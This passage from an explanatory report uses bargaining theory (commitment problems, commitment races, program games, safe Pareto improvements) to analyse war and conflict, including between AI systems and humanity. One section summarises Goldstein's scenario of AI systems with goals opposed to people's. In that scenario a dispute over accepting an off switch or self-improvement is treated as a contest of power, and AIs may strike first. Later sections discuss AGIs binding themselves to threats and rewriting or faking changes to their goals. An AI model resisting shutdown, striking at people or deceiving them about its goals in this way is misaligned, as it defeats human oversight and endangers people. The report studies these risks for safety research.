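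It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, fought to stop a rival from growing stronger. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. In his account, German leaders feared Russia's growth, and Russia could have broken any promise of restraint in the Balkans once it was strong enough. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk a war but was not enough to cause one. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that when they hold, whether war breaks out is effectively a matter of chance.

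### Do agents who agree on the odds fight?

In an online discussion of whether AI systems would coordinate better than people, one participant argued that two agents go to war only if they lack common knowledge of who would win. Common knowledge here means that each agent knows who would win, knows that the other knows, and so on. If AI systems are better at establishing such knowledge, they should fight less.

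Another participant replied with an example. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90 per cent chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking B on nine of the ten faces. But unless someone can enforce the result, A has no reason to honour it if it loses. A can invade anyway, still with a 90 per cent chance of winning, so agreeing to the roll would raise B's chance of being conquered from 90 to 99 per cent.

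Powell makes the same argument about any indivisible good, such as the holy site in Clifton's example. He compares drawing lots to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than a lawsuit but useless if the loser can still go to court. He therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war.

Rolling a die for the province doesn't help in the two-period example either. Suppose the declining state wins on eight faces out of ten, and the winner takes the province for both periods. If the rival wins the roll, the declining state attacks today. If the declining state wins, the rival waits and attacks tomorrow, when it can expect 0.6 from fighting and nothing from accepting the result.

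The optimistic claim holds when the odds of winning a war stay the same and the parties can divide the good. A split within Fearon's range then lasts without a court to enforce it, because each side gets more than it could by fighting, and this will still be true tomorrow. But the split itself must not change the odds. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, supposedly to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that limits this worry. If each small transfer of land changes the odds only slightly, the parties can keep making concessions and never fight. War requires a large jump in the odds, as when one side gains a mountain pass.

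Greater ability could still prevent some wars by helping both sides agree on the odds. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Fearon attributes much of this gap to secrets that Japan couldn't reveal without weakening its attack. But he notes that analysts with the same facts may also disagree because war is too complicated for them to work out. Better reasoning would help reduce this second kind of disagreement, which he suggests may be the more common one, since he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances because the other side stood firm.

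Better information doesn't always lead to peace. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because, as it became more certain of Hitler's aims, it learned that it was unwilling to satisfy them. He admits that this rests on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Long civil wars are perhaps stronger evidence, because after five years the fighters usually knew each other's strength and resolve quite well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least that long.

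### Why faster growth makes the problem worse

A rising state can avoid war by offering concessions now and promises that it will still want to keep later. If it grows fast, it has less of both to offer. To separate the speed of a shift in power from its size, suppose the province yields 1 unit in each of three periods and each side loses 0.2 by fighting. The declining state's chance of winning falls from 80 to 30 per cent whether the shift is fast or slow.

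| Declining state's chance of winning in periods 1, 2 and 3 | War in period 1 is worth | Peace is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 55%, 30% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 80%, 30%, 30% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

With the slower decline, the rival can expect 2 × 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.7 from a war over the remaining two units in period 2, but only 0.5 if it waits until period 3. The declining state can therefore keep up to 2.3 of the 3 units, which is more than it would get by attacking. With the faster decline, the rival can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 from a war in period 2. That leaves at most 1.8 for the declining state, so it attacks. The rival ends up equally strong in both cases, but with the faster decline it reaches that strength in period 2, when two units remain instead of one.

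An advantage in striking first can create a similar problem even when neither state is growing stronger over the long term. Suppose two states are evenly matched, war costs each of them 0.1, and whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. Each would need a share of at least 0.55 to leave the other alone, which adds up to 1.1 when there is only 1 to divide. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a state that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike. The usual remedy of rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad may fail too, because a state that loses the first exchange may not survive to punish the attacker. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause many wars by themselves. European governments had possessed the same weapons for years before July 1914.

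Powell also describes a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. If two states have to spend heavily on arms to deter each other, one of them may prefer a single war to paying that cost forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. This too is a failure of commitment, because both sides could save the money if they could bind themselves not to attack.

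### AI systems as the rising side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this model to a conflict in which humanity is the declining side. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, can reason about an opponent's moves, and have roughly human-level power. He then asks whether such a conflict would turn violent.

He expects power to shift towards the AI systems for three reasons. Developers can improve them steadily with more data and computing power. Some abilities may appear suddenly as the systems grow. AI systems may also help to build better AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next. If people foresee this shift, they may have reason to attack while they still can, and the AI systems may then have reason to strike first. A fast shift would also leave people less time to build their own strength or reach an understanding.

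Some of the most likely disputes would be about power itself. An AI system becomes easier to defeat if it accepts an off switch and harder to defeat if people let it improve itself. As with the Finnish islands, any compromise on these points changes the odds in later disputes.

Goldstein's evidence is weaker on how large the shifts would be. He relies on research from 2020 and 2022 showing that language models improve predictably with scale and that some of their test scores jump. A jump in a test score may mean little for the chance of winning a war, and Goldstein says there is no obvious way to convert test scores into chances of winning. He treats this uncertainty as another cause of war, since the two sides may disagree about who would win. But it could also make a preventive attack less likely. The declining state in the two-period example attacks because it knows exactly how power will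 shift, and people who don't expect to be overtaken don't have that reason to attack early.

Among other remedies, Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving themselves. The rising side might welcome a cap if it would otherwise be attacked. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting or giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. In the two-period example, suppose the rival holds back enough to leave the declining state a 50 per cent chance of winning a war tomorrow. The rival can then credibly concede 0.6, and both sides do better than in a war today. But the limit has to be hard to reverse, or the original problem returns.

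### What better means of commitment would do

With a reliable way to bind itself, the rival could solve the problem directly. It would promise to leave the declining state at least 0.5 tomorrow, which together with the whole yield today is worth as much as attacking. Any figure between 0.5 and 0.7 would suit both sides, so they would still have to choose one. (A 1998 model of Fearon's deals with how hard parties haggle over terms that will last.)

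An imperfect commitment can be enough. A penalty of 0.1 for going to war tomorrow would reduce the rival's gain from fighting from 0.6 to 0.5, which is just enough to make its promise credible. If the rival grew faster, so that the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow were only 0.1, the penalty would have to be 0.3.

Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that AI systems could avoid many of the failures of human diplomacy if they could commit much more reliably than people do. Greater general ability doesn't guarantee this. Early writers on AI often imagined compact designs that other agents could read and check. Current systems are produced by large-scale training, are hard to interpret, and may differ from each other far more than people do. Leskelä suggests that humans could even be better at showing that they are honest, because they share an evolutionary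 history and are adapted to social life. An agent could also secretly arrange something in the outside world that lets it break its word, and then redesign itself to be readable.

Alternatively, several AI systems could jointly build a much larger one to check their promises. This arbitrator would have to stay far more capable than the systems it checked, which could take a lot of resources if they kept improving. We don't know how large a lead it would need. Humans have billions of neurons and still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302. The systems might also build a joint successor to act for all of them.

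Reputation is a poor guarantee that a rising rival will keep its promises. An agent may keep its word while the stakes are low so that others will trust it when the stakes are high. Once it is strong enough to eliminate its rivals, it also has fewer future dealings that a bad reputation could harm.

Leskelä defines commitment ability as being able to give others an accurate picture of what one will do. An accurate picture isn't enough for a rising rival, because a declining state that could read its rival's plans perfectly would see that the rival intends to take at least 0.6 tomorrow, and would attack. To prevent the attack, the rival has to change what it will do, and the change has to last through every later upgrade.

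Like Clifton, Leskelä thinks the means of making such a change could arrive late, after AI systems have surpassed people at most other tasks. Before then, power could shift quickly without any way to make promises about the shift credible.

Leskelä also expects promises to be easier to verify than threats, because both parties to a promise want to check it, while the target of a threat can refuse to look. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they are too crude for most trade agreements but well suited to threats of destruction.

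## Two parties who each bind themselves first

The rising rival needed a way to bind itself to a promise. A bargainer can use the same ability to bind itself to a demand. This works well if the opponent is still free to give way, but badly if the opponent has just bound itself to a demand too.

### Giving up the freedom to concede

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked what settles a price when both sides know that a whole range of prices would suit them. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Each knows the other would accept any price in between rather than lose the deal, so neither can credibly insist on one. Schelling argued that the advantage goes to whoever visibly loses the ability to concede. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if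 he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth. Once the seller sees the bet, she can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

In the essay, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argues that intelligence and strength are not always advantages in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn one. A threat of mutual destruction doesn't deter an opponent who is not intelligent enough to understand it.

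Schelling thought that real negotiators often do something like the house buyer. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may tell their members that the company can easily afford $2, and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. After that, they can't settle for $1.60 without losing their jobs. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, and he concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator used the tactic on purpose.

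A commitment is also weaker if it is easy to undo. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, she sells for $16,000 and the third party gets nothing. The buyer would do better to bet with someone the seller can't find, or with many people at once.

### When both sides try it

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind anyone who says them. When two people bargain face to face, the first to say the words wins. But suppose they bargain by letter, and a signature binds the writer before the letter arrives. By the time the seller reads the buyer's final offer of $16,000, she may already have signed her own final offer of $19,000. Neither can change their price, so there is no sale.

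Anna and Ben face the same danger if each must commit to demanding either 60 or 40 of their 100 units before seeing the other's choice. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben demands 40 | Ben demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Anna demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If Anna asks for 40, she is certain to get it. If she thinks Ben will ask for 40 with probability *p*, asking for 60 gets her 60*p* on average, so she should ask for 60 if *p* is more than two-thirds.

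Suppose Anna and Ben have both learned from long experience that three-quarters of the bargainers in their world ask for 40. A demand for 60 then brings 45 on average, so both demand 60 and get nothing. Their belief about other bargainers and their arithmetic were correct. When a quarter of bargainers ask for 60, two of them will meet in one encounter out of sixteen.

Thinking harder doesn't obviously help. If Anna realises that Ben is doing the same calculation, she should expect him to ask for 60, and so ask for 40 herself. Ben can reason in the same way, but if both ask for 40, they waste 20 units, and either could have gained by asking for 60. The only belief that both can hold and that their behaviour will confirm is that the other asks for 40 exactly two-thirds of the time. They then both ask for 60 in one encounter out of nine and average 40 each, which either could have guaranteed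 by always asking for 40.

The confidence a party needs also depends on how bad a collision would be for it. If a collision still left Anna with 10 units, she would ask for 60 whenever *p* was above 0.6. If she lost 40 units in a collision, *p* would have to be above 0.8.

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's account into a formal model. Each side announces a demand and only afterwards learns how much it would lose by backing down. For example, a politician who has promised voters to stand firm may find that they have forgotten the promise, or that they will vote her out if she breaks it. Each side knows only its own loss when it decides whether to back down. Each is tempted to try to commit itself, because its own loss may turn out large and the other's small, so that the other side backs down. If both losses turn out large, neither side backs down, and the deal fails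 even though both knew from the start what it was worth to each of them.

A simplified version shows how the strength of commitment matters. Suppose Anna and Ben can each try to bind themselves, and each attempt works with probability *q*. If only one attempt works, that party demands almost everything and the other accepts the little that is left. If neither works, they split the 100 units evenly, and if both work, they get nothing. When both try, each averages 50(1 − *q*²). If only one tries, the other averages only 50(1 − *q*).

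| Chance that an attempt works | Chance of deadlock if both try | Average for each if both try | Average for a party who alone doesn't try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 49.5 | 45 |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5 | 25 |
| 90% | 81% | 9.5 | 5 |

In each row, each party does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, but both end up with less than the 50 they would each get if commitment were impossible. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it gets worse as commitments become more reliable. Tatur found in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that outcomes approach a version of Nash's bargaining solution as both sides' power to commit shrinks to nothing.

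In the special case where attempts to commit always work, a party who is sure that the other has bound itself gains nothing by doing the same. One side may then take almost everything without a fight. But if nothing determines which side that will be, both may still commit and get nothing.

Bargainers do better in some versions of the theory. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, how firmly each side can commit depends on both sides' demands. Bargainers who are familiar with each other, meaning that they would renegotiate whenever another plan would make both better off, agree at once. Other equilibria of the same model involve delay.

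### A small chance that the other side is stubborn

A bargainer may not need a real commitment if it can pass for someone who has one. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied parties who each have a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that they insist on a fixed share and never take less. A reasonable party can gain by imitating an obstinate one. Levin (2006), in lecture notes with the same title, gives a simpler version that makes the resulting loss easy to calculate.

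Suppose Anna and Ben each demand 60. Each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is obstinate, and each week of waiting reduces a deal's value to a reasonable party by 5 per cent. Ben could give in now and take 40. If he waits a week, he loses about 2 units (5 per cent of 40), but he gains 20 if Anna gives in first. Waiting is just worthwhile if she gives in at a rate of about 10 per cent a week. He would never concede if she were likely to give in faster, and would concede at once if she were slower. The same applies to Anna, so in equilibrium each gives in at that rate.

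Only reasonable parties give in, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. After about 46 weeks, anyone still holding out must be obstinate. Half of these disputes last more than three and a half weeks. One in 10,000 never ends, because both sides are obstinate.

A reasonable party averages 40, the same as it would have got by giving in on the first day. The waiting uses up roughly all 20 units in dispute. Neither side can escape this by proving that it is reasonable, because Levin notes that doing so basically means admitting defeat.

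Abreu and Gul also found that the delay shrinks towards zero as the chance of obstinacy does. In the example, this happens only if the two sides differ in some way. Suppose Ben loses 6 per cent a week by waiting while Anna still loses 5. He is now the weaker party and may give in at the very start. The chance that he does is 54 per cent if each side has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, and 90 per cent if that chance is one in a million. If the parties can also imitate many different kinds of obstinate bargainer, they end up with shares that reflect their patience, so two equally patient parties get half each.

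So when obstinacy is rare enough, it determines who gets what but wastes very little. But Abreu and Gul take its frequency as given. If parties can choose to be obstinate and expect to gain by it, there is no reason to assume it will stay rare.

### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that artificial agents might have strong reasons to bind themselves too early. He focuses on agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and it will give in to a credible threat unless it worries about its reputation. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does.

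"Before" here refers to what an agent has learned about its opponent when it chooses, not to clock time. If Anna works out that Ben has bound himself to demand 60, her best reply is 40, so she might prefer to bind herself before working it out. Schelling similarly noticed that a bargainer nobody can reach has an advantage if the other side knows this, because no message can deter that bargainer from making a commitment.

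Both agents would choose wiser commitments if they took longer to study the world and each other, but each gains by committing before the other does. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that capable agents would foresee the disaster. The agents may bind themselves while they are still much less wise than they will later become. For example, two AGIs might each resolve early to punish bullies, then discover years later that they disagree about which demands count as bullying.

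Another objection is that people make few devastating threats, so AGIs might not either. Kokotajlo replies that people can rarely bind themselves for life. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't commit to it. A program might be able to bind itself permanently by changing its own code. It might also be able to prove more easily that it had done so, and it might be harder to retaliate against. These arguments are conjectures, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that the problem is big.

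The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a more concrete case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are competing for a resource, and each can build a successor that is bound to demand 60 per cent of it. After one AI locks in this demand, the other may lock in 60 per cent as well before it can verify the first AI's commitment. Both then discover that they have made an agreement impossible.

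Quicker verification makes collisions less likely when two AIs commit at random times, but it may not help when they race to commit first. If each AI locked in its demand at a random moment over ten days, and verification took one day, then 19 per cent of the time neither would see the other's commitment before making its own. Cutting verification to half a day would reduce this to about 10 per cent. In a race, though, the moments aren't random, and if both AIs act at the first opportunity, even a very short delay is long enough for a collision.

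Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* finds a related danger in take-it-or-leave-it offers that the receiver sees only imperfectly. The receiver must sometimes reject an offer, even when both sides know each other's preferences. Otherwise the proposer could make a slightly worse offer and hope the receiver didn't notice. The risk of rejection rises as offers become harder to see.

### Why not promise to back down?

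An AI that can make conditional commitments could try to avoid a clash by demanding 60 per cent but giving way if it finds that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. The other side may exploit this rule, as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains.

Suppose Anna binds herself to demand 60, with an escape clause that lowers her demand to 40 if Ben has also demanded 60. Ben can then ask for 60 and be sure of getting it. Without the clause, he would need to be more than two-thirds confident that she would ask for 40 before he risked asking for 60. If the clause instead commits her to accept whatever he leaves, he can ask for 99. Anna can foresee this, so she may prefer a demand with no escape clause, and Ben may decide the same.

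The escape clause does no harm if Ben can't see or guess it before he chooses, because then it can't affect his demand. But a commitment works as a threat only if others can see it, and an agent that makes its demand easy to inspect will often reveal the escape clause too.

### Would rational agents find a way out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, doubts that commitment races would trap truly rational agents. He developed timeless decision theory because he didn't believe that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to betray each other in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommends the same suspicion of commitment races. He thinks races happen only among agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that appears to have committed itself. He is especially doubtful of any argument in which the agent that thinks less ends up with the larger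 share.

He also proposes a rule for responding to an unfair demand. Suppose Ben considers 50 fair and Anna demands 60. If Ben always accepts, she gains by asking for too much. If he always refuses, they get nothing whenever they honestly disagree about what is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Ben accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. Anna then averages slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so she would have done better to ask for 50. For any demand *d* above 50, he accepts with a probability slightly below 50/*d*.

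| Anna demands | Ben accepts just under | Anna averages just under | Ben averages just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 times in 6 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 80 | 5 times in 8 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 5 times in 9 | 50 | 5.6 |

Anna can't get around this by committing earlier, because Ben's answer depends on what she demands, not on how firmly she demands it. But his rule is itself a commitment, because when the time comes to refuse, he would be better off taking the 40. The rule therefore works only if Anna believes he will refuse about one time in six.

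The rule might encourage people to turn themselves into objects that can't negotiate, since nobody gains by punishing a boulder for blocking the road. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* considers whether an agent might make itself into a boulder, or send one, such as a customer-service worker with no authority to discuss a refund. (Schelling recommended something similar when he wrote about agents whose instructions are hard to change.) One reply there is that a sensible agent wouldn't make decisions in a way that rewards others for becoming boulders. That removes the incentive for anyone who knows how the agent decides, but the agent must still deal with anyone who already can't negotiate.

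DiGiovanni (2023) answers these arguments in detail in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He first objects to the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that could always secure a deal both sides wanted might be no better at settling a dispute over which deal to make.

DiGiovanni then asks when a policy of making fair demands, and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness, would prevent conflict. It could do so if nearly all capable agents adopted it. If Anna knew that Ben's reasoning would exactly mirror hers, she would know that a greedy demand from her meant a greedy demand from him, and would ask for a fair share. But two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model a situation or what evidence they notice. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents,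 so that different methods worked well for them. And they may have to bargain over high stakes long before they reach their full capability.

The other possibility is that each opponent looks at the fair policy and chooses its best reply. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can count on this. Ben refuses to let Anna's demand determine his policy, because he doesn't want her to exploit him. Anna may refuse to let his policy determine her demand for the same reason. If she bound herself to 60 before learning about his rule, they still end up with nothing about one time in six. Others can still harm a party who never gives in to threats, though they may not be able to exploit it.

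Because the rule is lenient, it is also a weak deterrent when only some people follow it. Suppose half of the people Anna might meet accept any demand and the other half follow Yudkowsky's rule. Demanding 60 then brings her almost 55 on average, which is more than the 50 she would get from a fair split. If the second half refused every unfair demand outright, the same demand would bring her only 30. Ben can deter her more strongly by refusing more often, but he then loses more deals with people who sincerely believe that 60 is fair.

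In another of Yudkowsky's proposals, each side makes a series of offers, each worse for itself than the last and slightly worse for the other side too. Suppose Anna thinks a 60–40 split in her favour is fair, and Ben thinks the reverse. Her offers give her 60, 57, 54 and so on, and give him 40, 39, 38 and so on. If his offers mirror hers, the two lists meet at 30 each. This wastes 40 units but is far better than nothing. Neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness, because the lists would then meet at a split worse for both.

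DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure works once both parties have agreed to it, but argues that one of them might refuse. An AI that doesn't much mind conflict, and is confident that its opponent will back down, may prefer to keep the opponent afraid of conflict, because joining the procedure would let the opponent safely demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard to verify. A similar worry arises for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

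Some people hope that agents could avoid the race by being "updateless". An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned certain facts, so it doesn't have to rush to commit before learning them. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent hasty commitments that overlook something obvious. But if Anna and Ben both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, each is again choosing without seeing the other's choice, and each will still ask for 60 if they started out confident enough.

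DiGiovanni nonetheless expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because a wider range of opponents will accept them, and evolution tends to favour a preference for fairness. But he claims that the arguments he criticises don't establish this conclusion, and that AGIs with unfamiliar values might not weigh the risks as people do.

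That seems to be a reasonable reading of the debate, which rests on arguments and small models rather than observations of such agents. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's rule, one participant who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 said he didn't know how to turn the rule into a general theory of decision. Another expected AGIs to handle these situations much better than people, who mostly manage to live together despite being bad at them. The first participant replied that systems which learn from people might also learn to give in to threats. The outcome depends heavily on what agents expect of each other, because threats are less worth making when many potential victims resist.

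### Changing what one wants

The house buyer used a bet to change his own incentives. An artificial agent might be able to do this more directly, by rewriting its utility function, which determines how much it values each outcome. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AGI would have reason to do so if it cared how others treated it, others could at least partly observe the change, and it expected the change to bring better results as judged by its old utility function.

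In their example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly rewrites itself so that it would suffer enormously without at least $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both do this, they get nothing. The rewrite makes an agent's demand firm only if the agent comes to dislike accepting a small share more than having no deal. If it would suffer just as much from missing out on the $80 when there is no deal, it would still take $20 over nothing.

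When two such agents deadlock, each has lost a share of $100, judged by the preferences they started with. Judged by their new preferences, the deadlock is no more a bargaining failure than it would be between two thoroughly spiteful parties. Neither will regret it or want to renegotiate, whereas two people whose letters had crossed would at least look for a way to cancel them.

An agent could also resist threats by rewriting itself so that it would suffer if it gave in to blackmail. But it would need a definition of blackmail. Miller and colleagues ask what separates an opponent who insists on $80 from one who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 coffee until the customer pays. If the definition is too broad, the agent will turn down ordinary trades.

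The title of their paper refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They think competition could weaken this independence, because a more intelligent agent would see more ways to gain by changing its goals. If they are right, greater intelligence could make firm demands more common. It could also make reputation less useful, because an agent that has broken its word can win back trust by rewriting itself again, and so has less to lose by cheating.

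An agent would gain even more by only pretending to change, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. If Anna really has made herself unable to accept less than 80 and Ben doesn't believe it, he will hold out for 50, expecting her to give way, which she can no longer do.

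## Programs that can read each other's code

If Ben could read the program that makes Anna's decisions, he would know whether she had really bound herself to 80 or was only pretending. Game theorists have studied an ideal version of this situation called a program game. Each party submits a computer program to act for it, and each program receives the other's full text before acting. Nobody can change a program after submitting it, so proof and commitment are both perfect. Real agents fall short of this, but the ideal case helps to separate the bargaining failures that better proof and firmer promises could fix from those that would remain.

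### Keeping a deal with an exact copy

In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's code is the same as its own, and otherwise defects.

Suppose Anna submits this program, with the same payoffs as before. If Ben submits an exact copy, the texts match, both programs keep the deal, and he gets 3. If he submits anything else, Anna's program breaks the deal, and he gets 1 if his program breaks it too and 0 if it doesn't. So an exact copy is his best reply. The same reasoning applies to Anna, so the two copies form an equilibrium.

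| | Ben: always keep | Ben: always break | Ben: McAfee's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna: always keep** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Anna: always break** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Anna: McAfee's program** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the ordinary game, Anna could break the deal while Ben kept it. She can't do that if Ben uses McAfee's program, because any change to her program's text changes what his program does. Neither side has to trust the other or predict anything, since comparing the two texts is enough. But two programs that always break the deal are also an equilibrium, because no reply to such a program earns more than 1.

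Both programs also break the deal if Ben's copy contains one extra blank line, because the texts then differ. The economists Peters and Szentes criticised this kind of construction in 2012 for cooperating only with exact programs specified in advance. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program in 2019. It usually simulates the other program and treats it the way it would be treated in return. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each also has a small chance of keeping the deal without running the other. If that chance is 1 in 100, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average.

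### Many stable deals

Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea "program equilibrium" in 2004 and showed that it applies far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. The parties pick a target outcome. Each program plays its part in the target if the other program is the expected one. Otherwise, it limits the other party to its guaranteed minimum, which is the most that party can secure whatever anyone else does. Nobody gains by submitting a different program as long as the target gives everyone at least that minimum. The 2010 theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which supported the optimists at the start of this report, extends this result to outcomes the parties reach by randomising together. Economists call such results folk theorems.

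In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guaranteed minimum is 1, so 3 each is a stable outcome, but so are many others. Suppose Anna's program consults a random number that both programs can see. Half the time both keep the deal, and half the time she breaks it while Ben keeps it. She averages 3.5 and he averages 1.5. Ben would prefer an even deal, but once Anna has handed in this program, his choice is between 1.5 and 1. He could also hand in the mirror image, which would give him 3.5 if Anna handed in the same program. If they both hand in the version that favours themselves, the texts don't match, both programs break the deal, and each gets 1.

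Perfect verification removes the temptation to break a deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players now face a dispute over which deal to make, as they already did in Chicken.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how such a dispute can end badly. Anna and Ben each have an AI assistant arrange a meeting between them, and the assistants must agree on one of three times. The first is worth 3 to Anna and 1 to Ben, the second is worth 1 to Anna and 3 to Ben, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both get nothing.

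Anna thinks Ben may have chosen a flexible program, which picks his favourite time but switches to hers if it reads that her program will always pick hers. She could hand in an immovable program, which always picks her favourite time. This would bring her 3 if Ben's program is flexible and nothing if his is immovable too, while giving way would bring her 1 for certain. She should therefore choose the immovable program if she thinks the chance that Ben's is flexible is more than one in three. If Ben reasons the same way about her, both hand in immovable programs and miss the meeting. Their programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't prevent the failure because Anna and Ben each had to choose a program before seeing the other's.

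### Revealing a secret only to a party already bound

The folk theorems above assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended the approach to parties with private information. Their example is two countries on the verge of war, and it is easiest to follow with round numbers.

One country offers its neighbour a share of a territory worth 100, and the neighbour accepts or fights. War costs each side 10. The neighbour would win 60 per cent of the time if its army is strong and 20 per cent if it is weak, and the first country thinks there is a one in five chance that it is strong. A strong neighbour rejects anything below 50, and a weak one anything below 10. If the first country offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when the neighbour is weak and fights a war worth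 30 to it when the neighbour is strong, an average of 78. So it offers 10, and a strong neighbour fights. The war is worth 30 to the first country and 50 to the neighbour, so both would have done better by splitting the territory 40 to 60.

If the strong neighbour let inspectors count its troops, they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose a surprise attack on the weak point would gain the first country 5 and cost the neighbour 30, while an attack on the other place would cost the attacker 10. The first country would attack only if it knew which place was weak. The neighbour therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the unraveling that solves simpler cases never starts.

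With programs, the neighbour can admit the inspectors only if the other country's program is already bound to offer a fair split and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, the neighbour's program reveals nothing and resorts to punishment. This could become circular, because each side's disclosure may depend on the other's. In their main theorem, DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this as McAfee does, by making each side's behaviour depend on which program the other has submitted. They also construct more tolerant programs, based on Oesterheld's, that come arbitrarily close to an exact equilibrium.

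They prove that any achievable outcome can then be an equilibrium if each party, knowing its own secret, expects at least the payoff the others could hold it to without learning that secret or revealing their own. This includes efficient outcomes that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out for a buyer and seller who can only report their valuations. Françoise Forges's 2013 result also required each party to have an incentive to report its secret honestly, because the parties could bind themselves conditionally but could not prove their secrets.

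The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The parties must initially agree on how likely each possible secret is. Each must be able to prove its exact secret and unable to fake one. Their commitments must cover both what they reveal and what they do afterwards, and they need a source of randomness that everyone trusts. Even then, the theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. Two countries that submit programs built around different ideas of a fair split will reveal nothing to each other and may still fight.

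### Making a collision cheaper

A safe Pareto improvement reduces the damage when the parties' demands turn out to be incompatible. It leaves those demands unchanged and doesn't settle which deal is right.

Suppose that in the game where Anna and Ben each demand 40 or 60 of their 100 units, a collision now leads to a lawsuit that leaves each 40 units worse off than when they began. As before, Anna should ask for 60 only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that Ben will ask for 40. If each is 90 per cent sure that the other will ask for 40, both ask for 60 and each loses 40 units.

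Suppose they agree beforehand on a fallback. If their demands are incompatible, they give 80 units to a museum and keep 10 each. They also bind themselves to bargain exactly as they would have without it.

| Demands (Anna, Ben) | Without the fallback | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 60, 60 | −40, −40 | 10, 10 |

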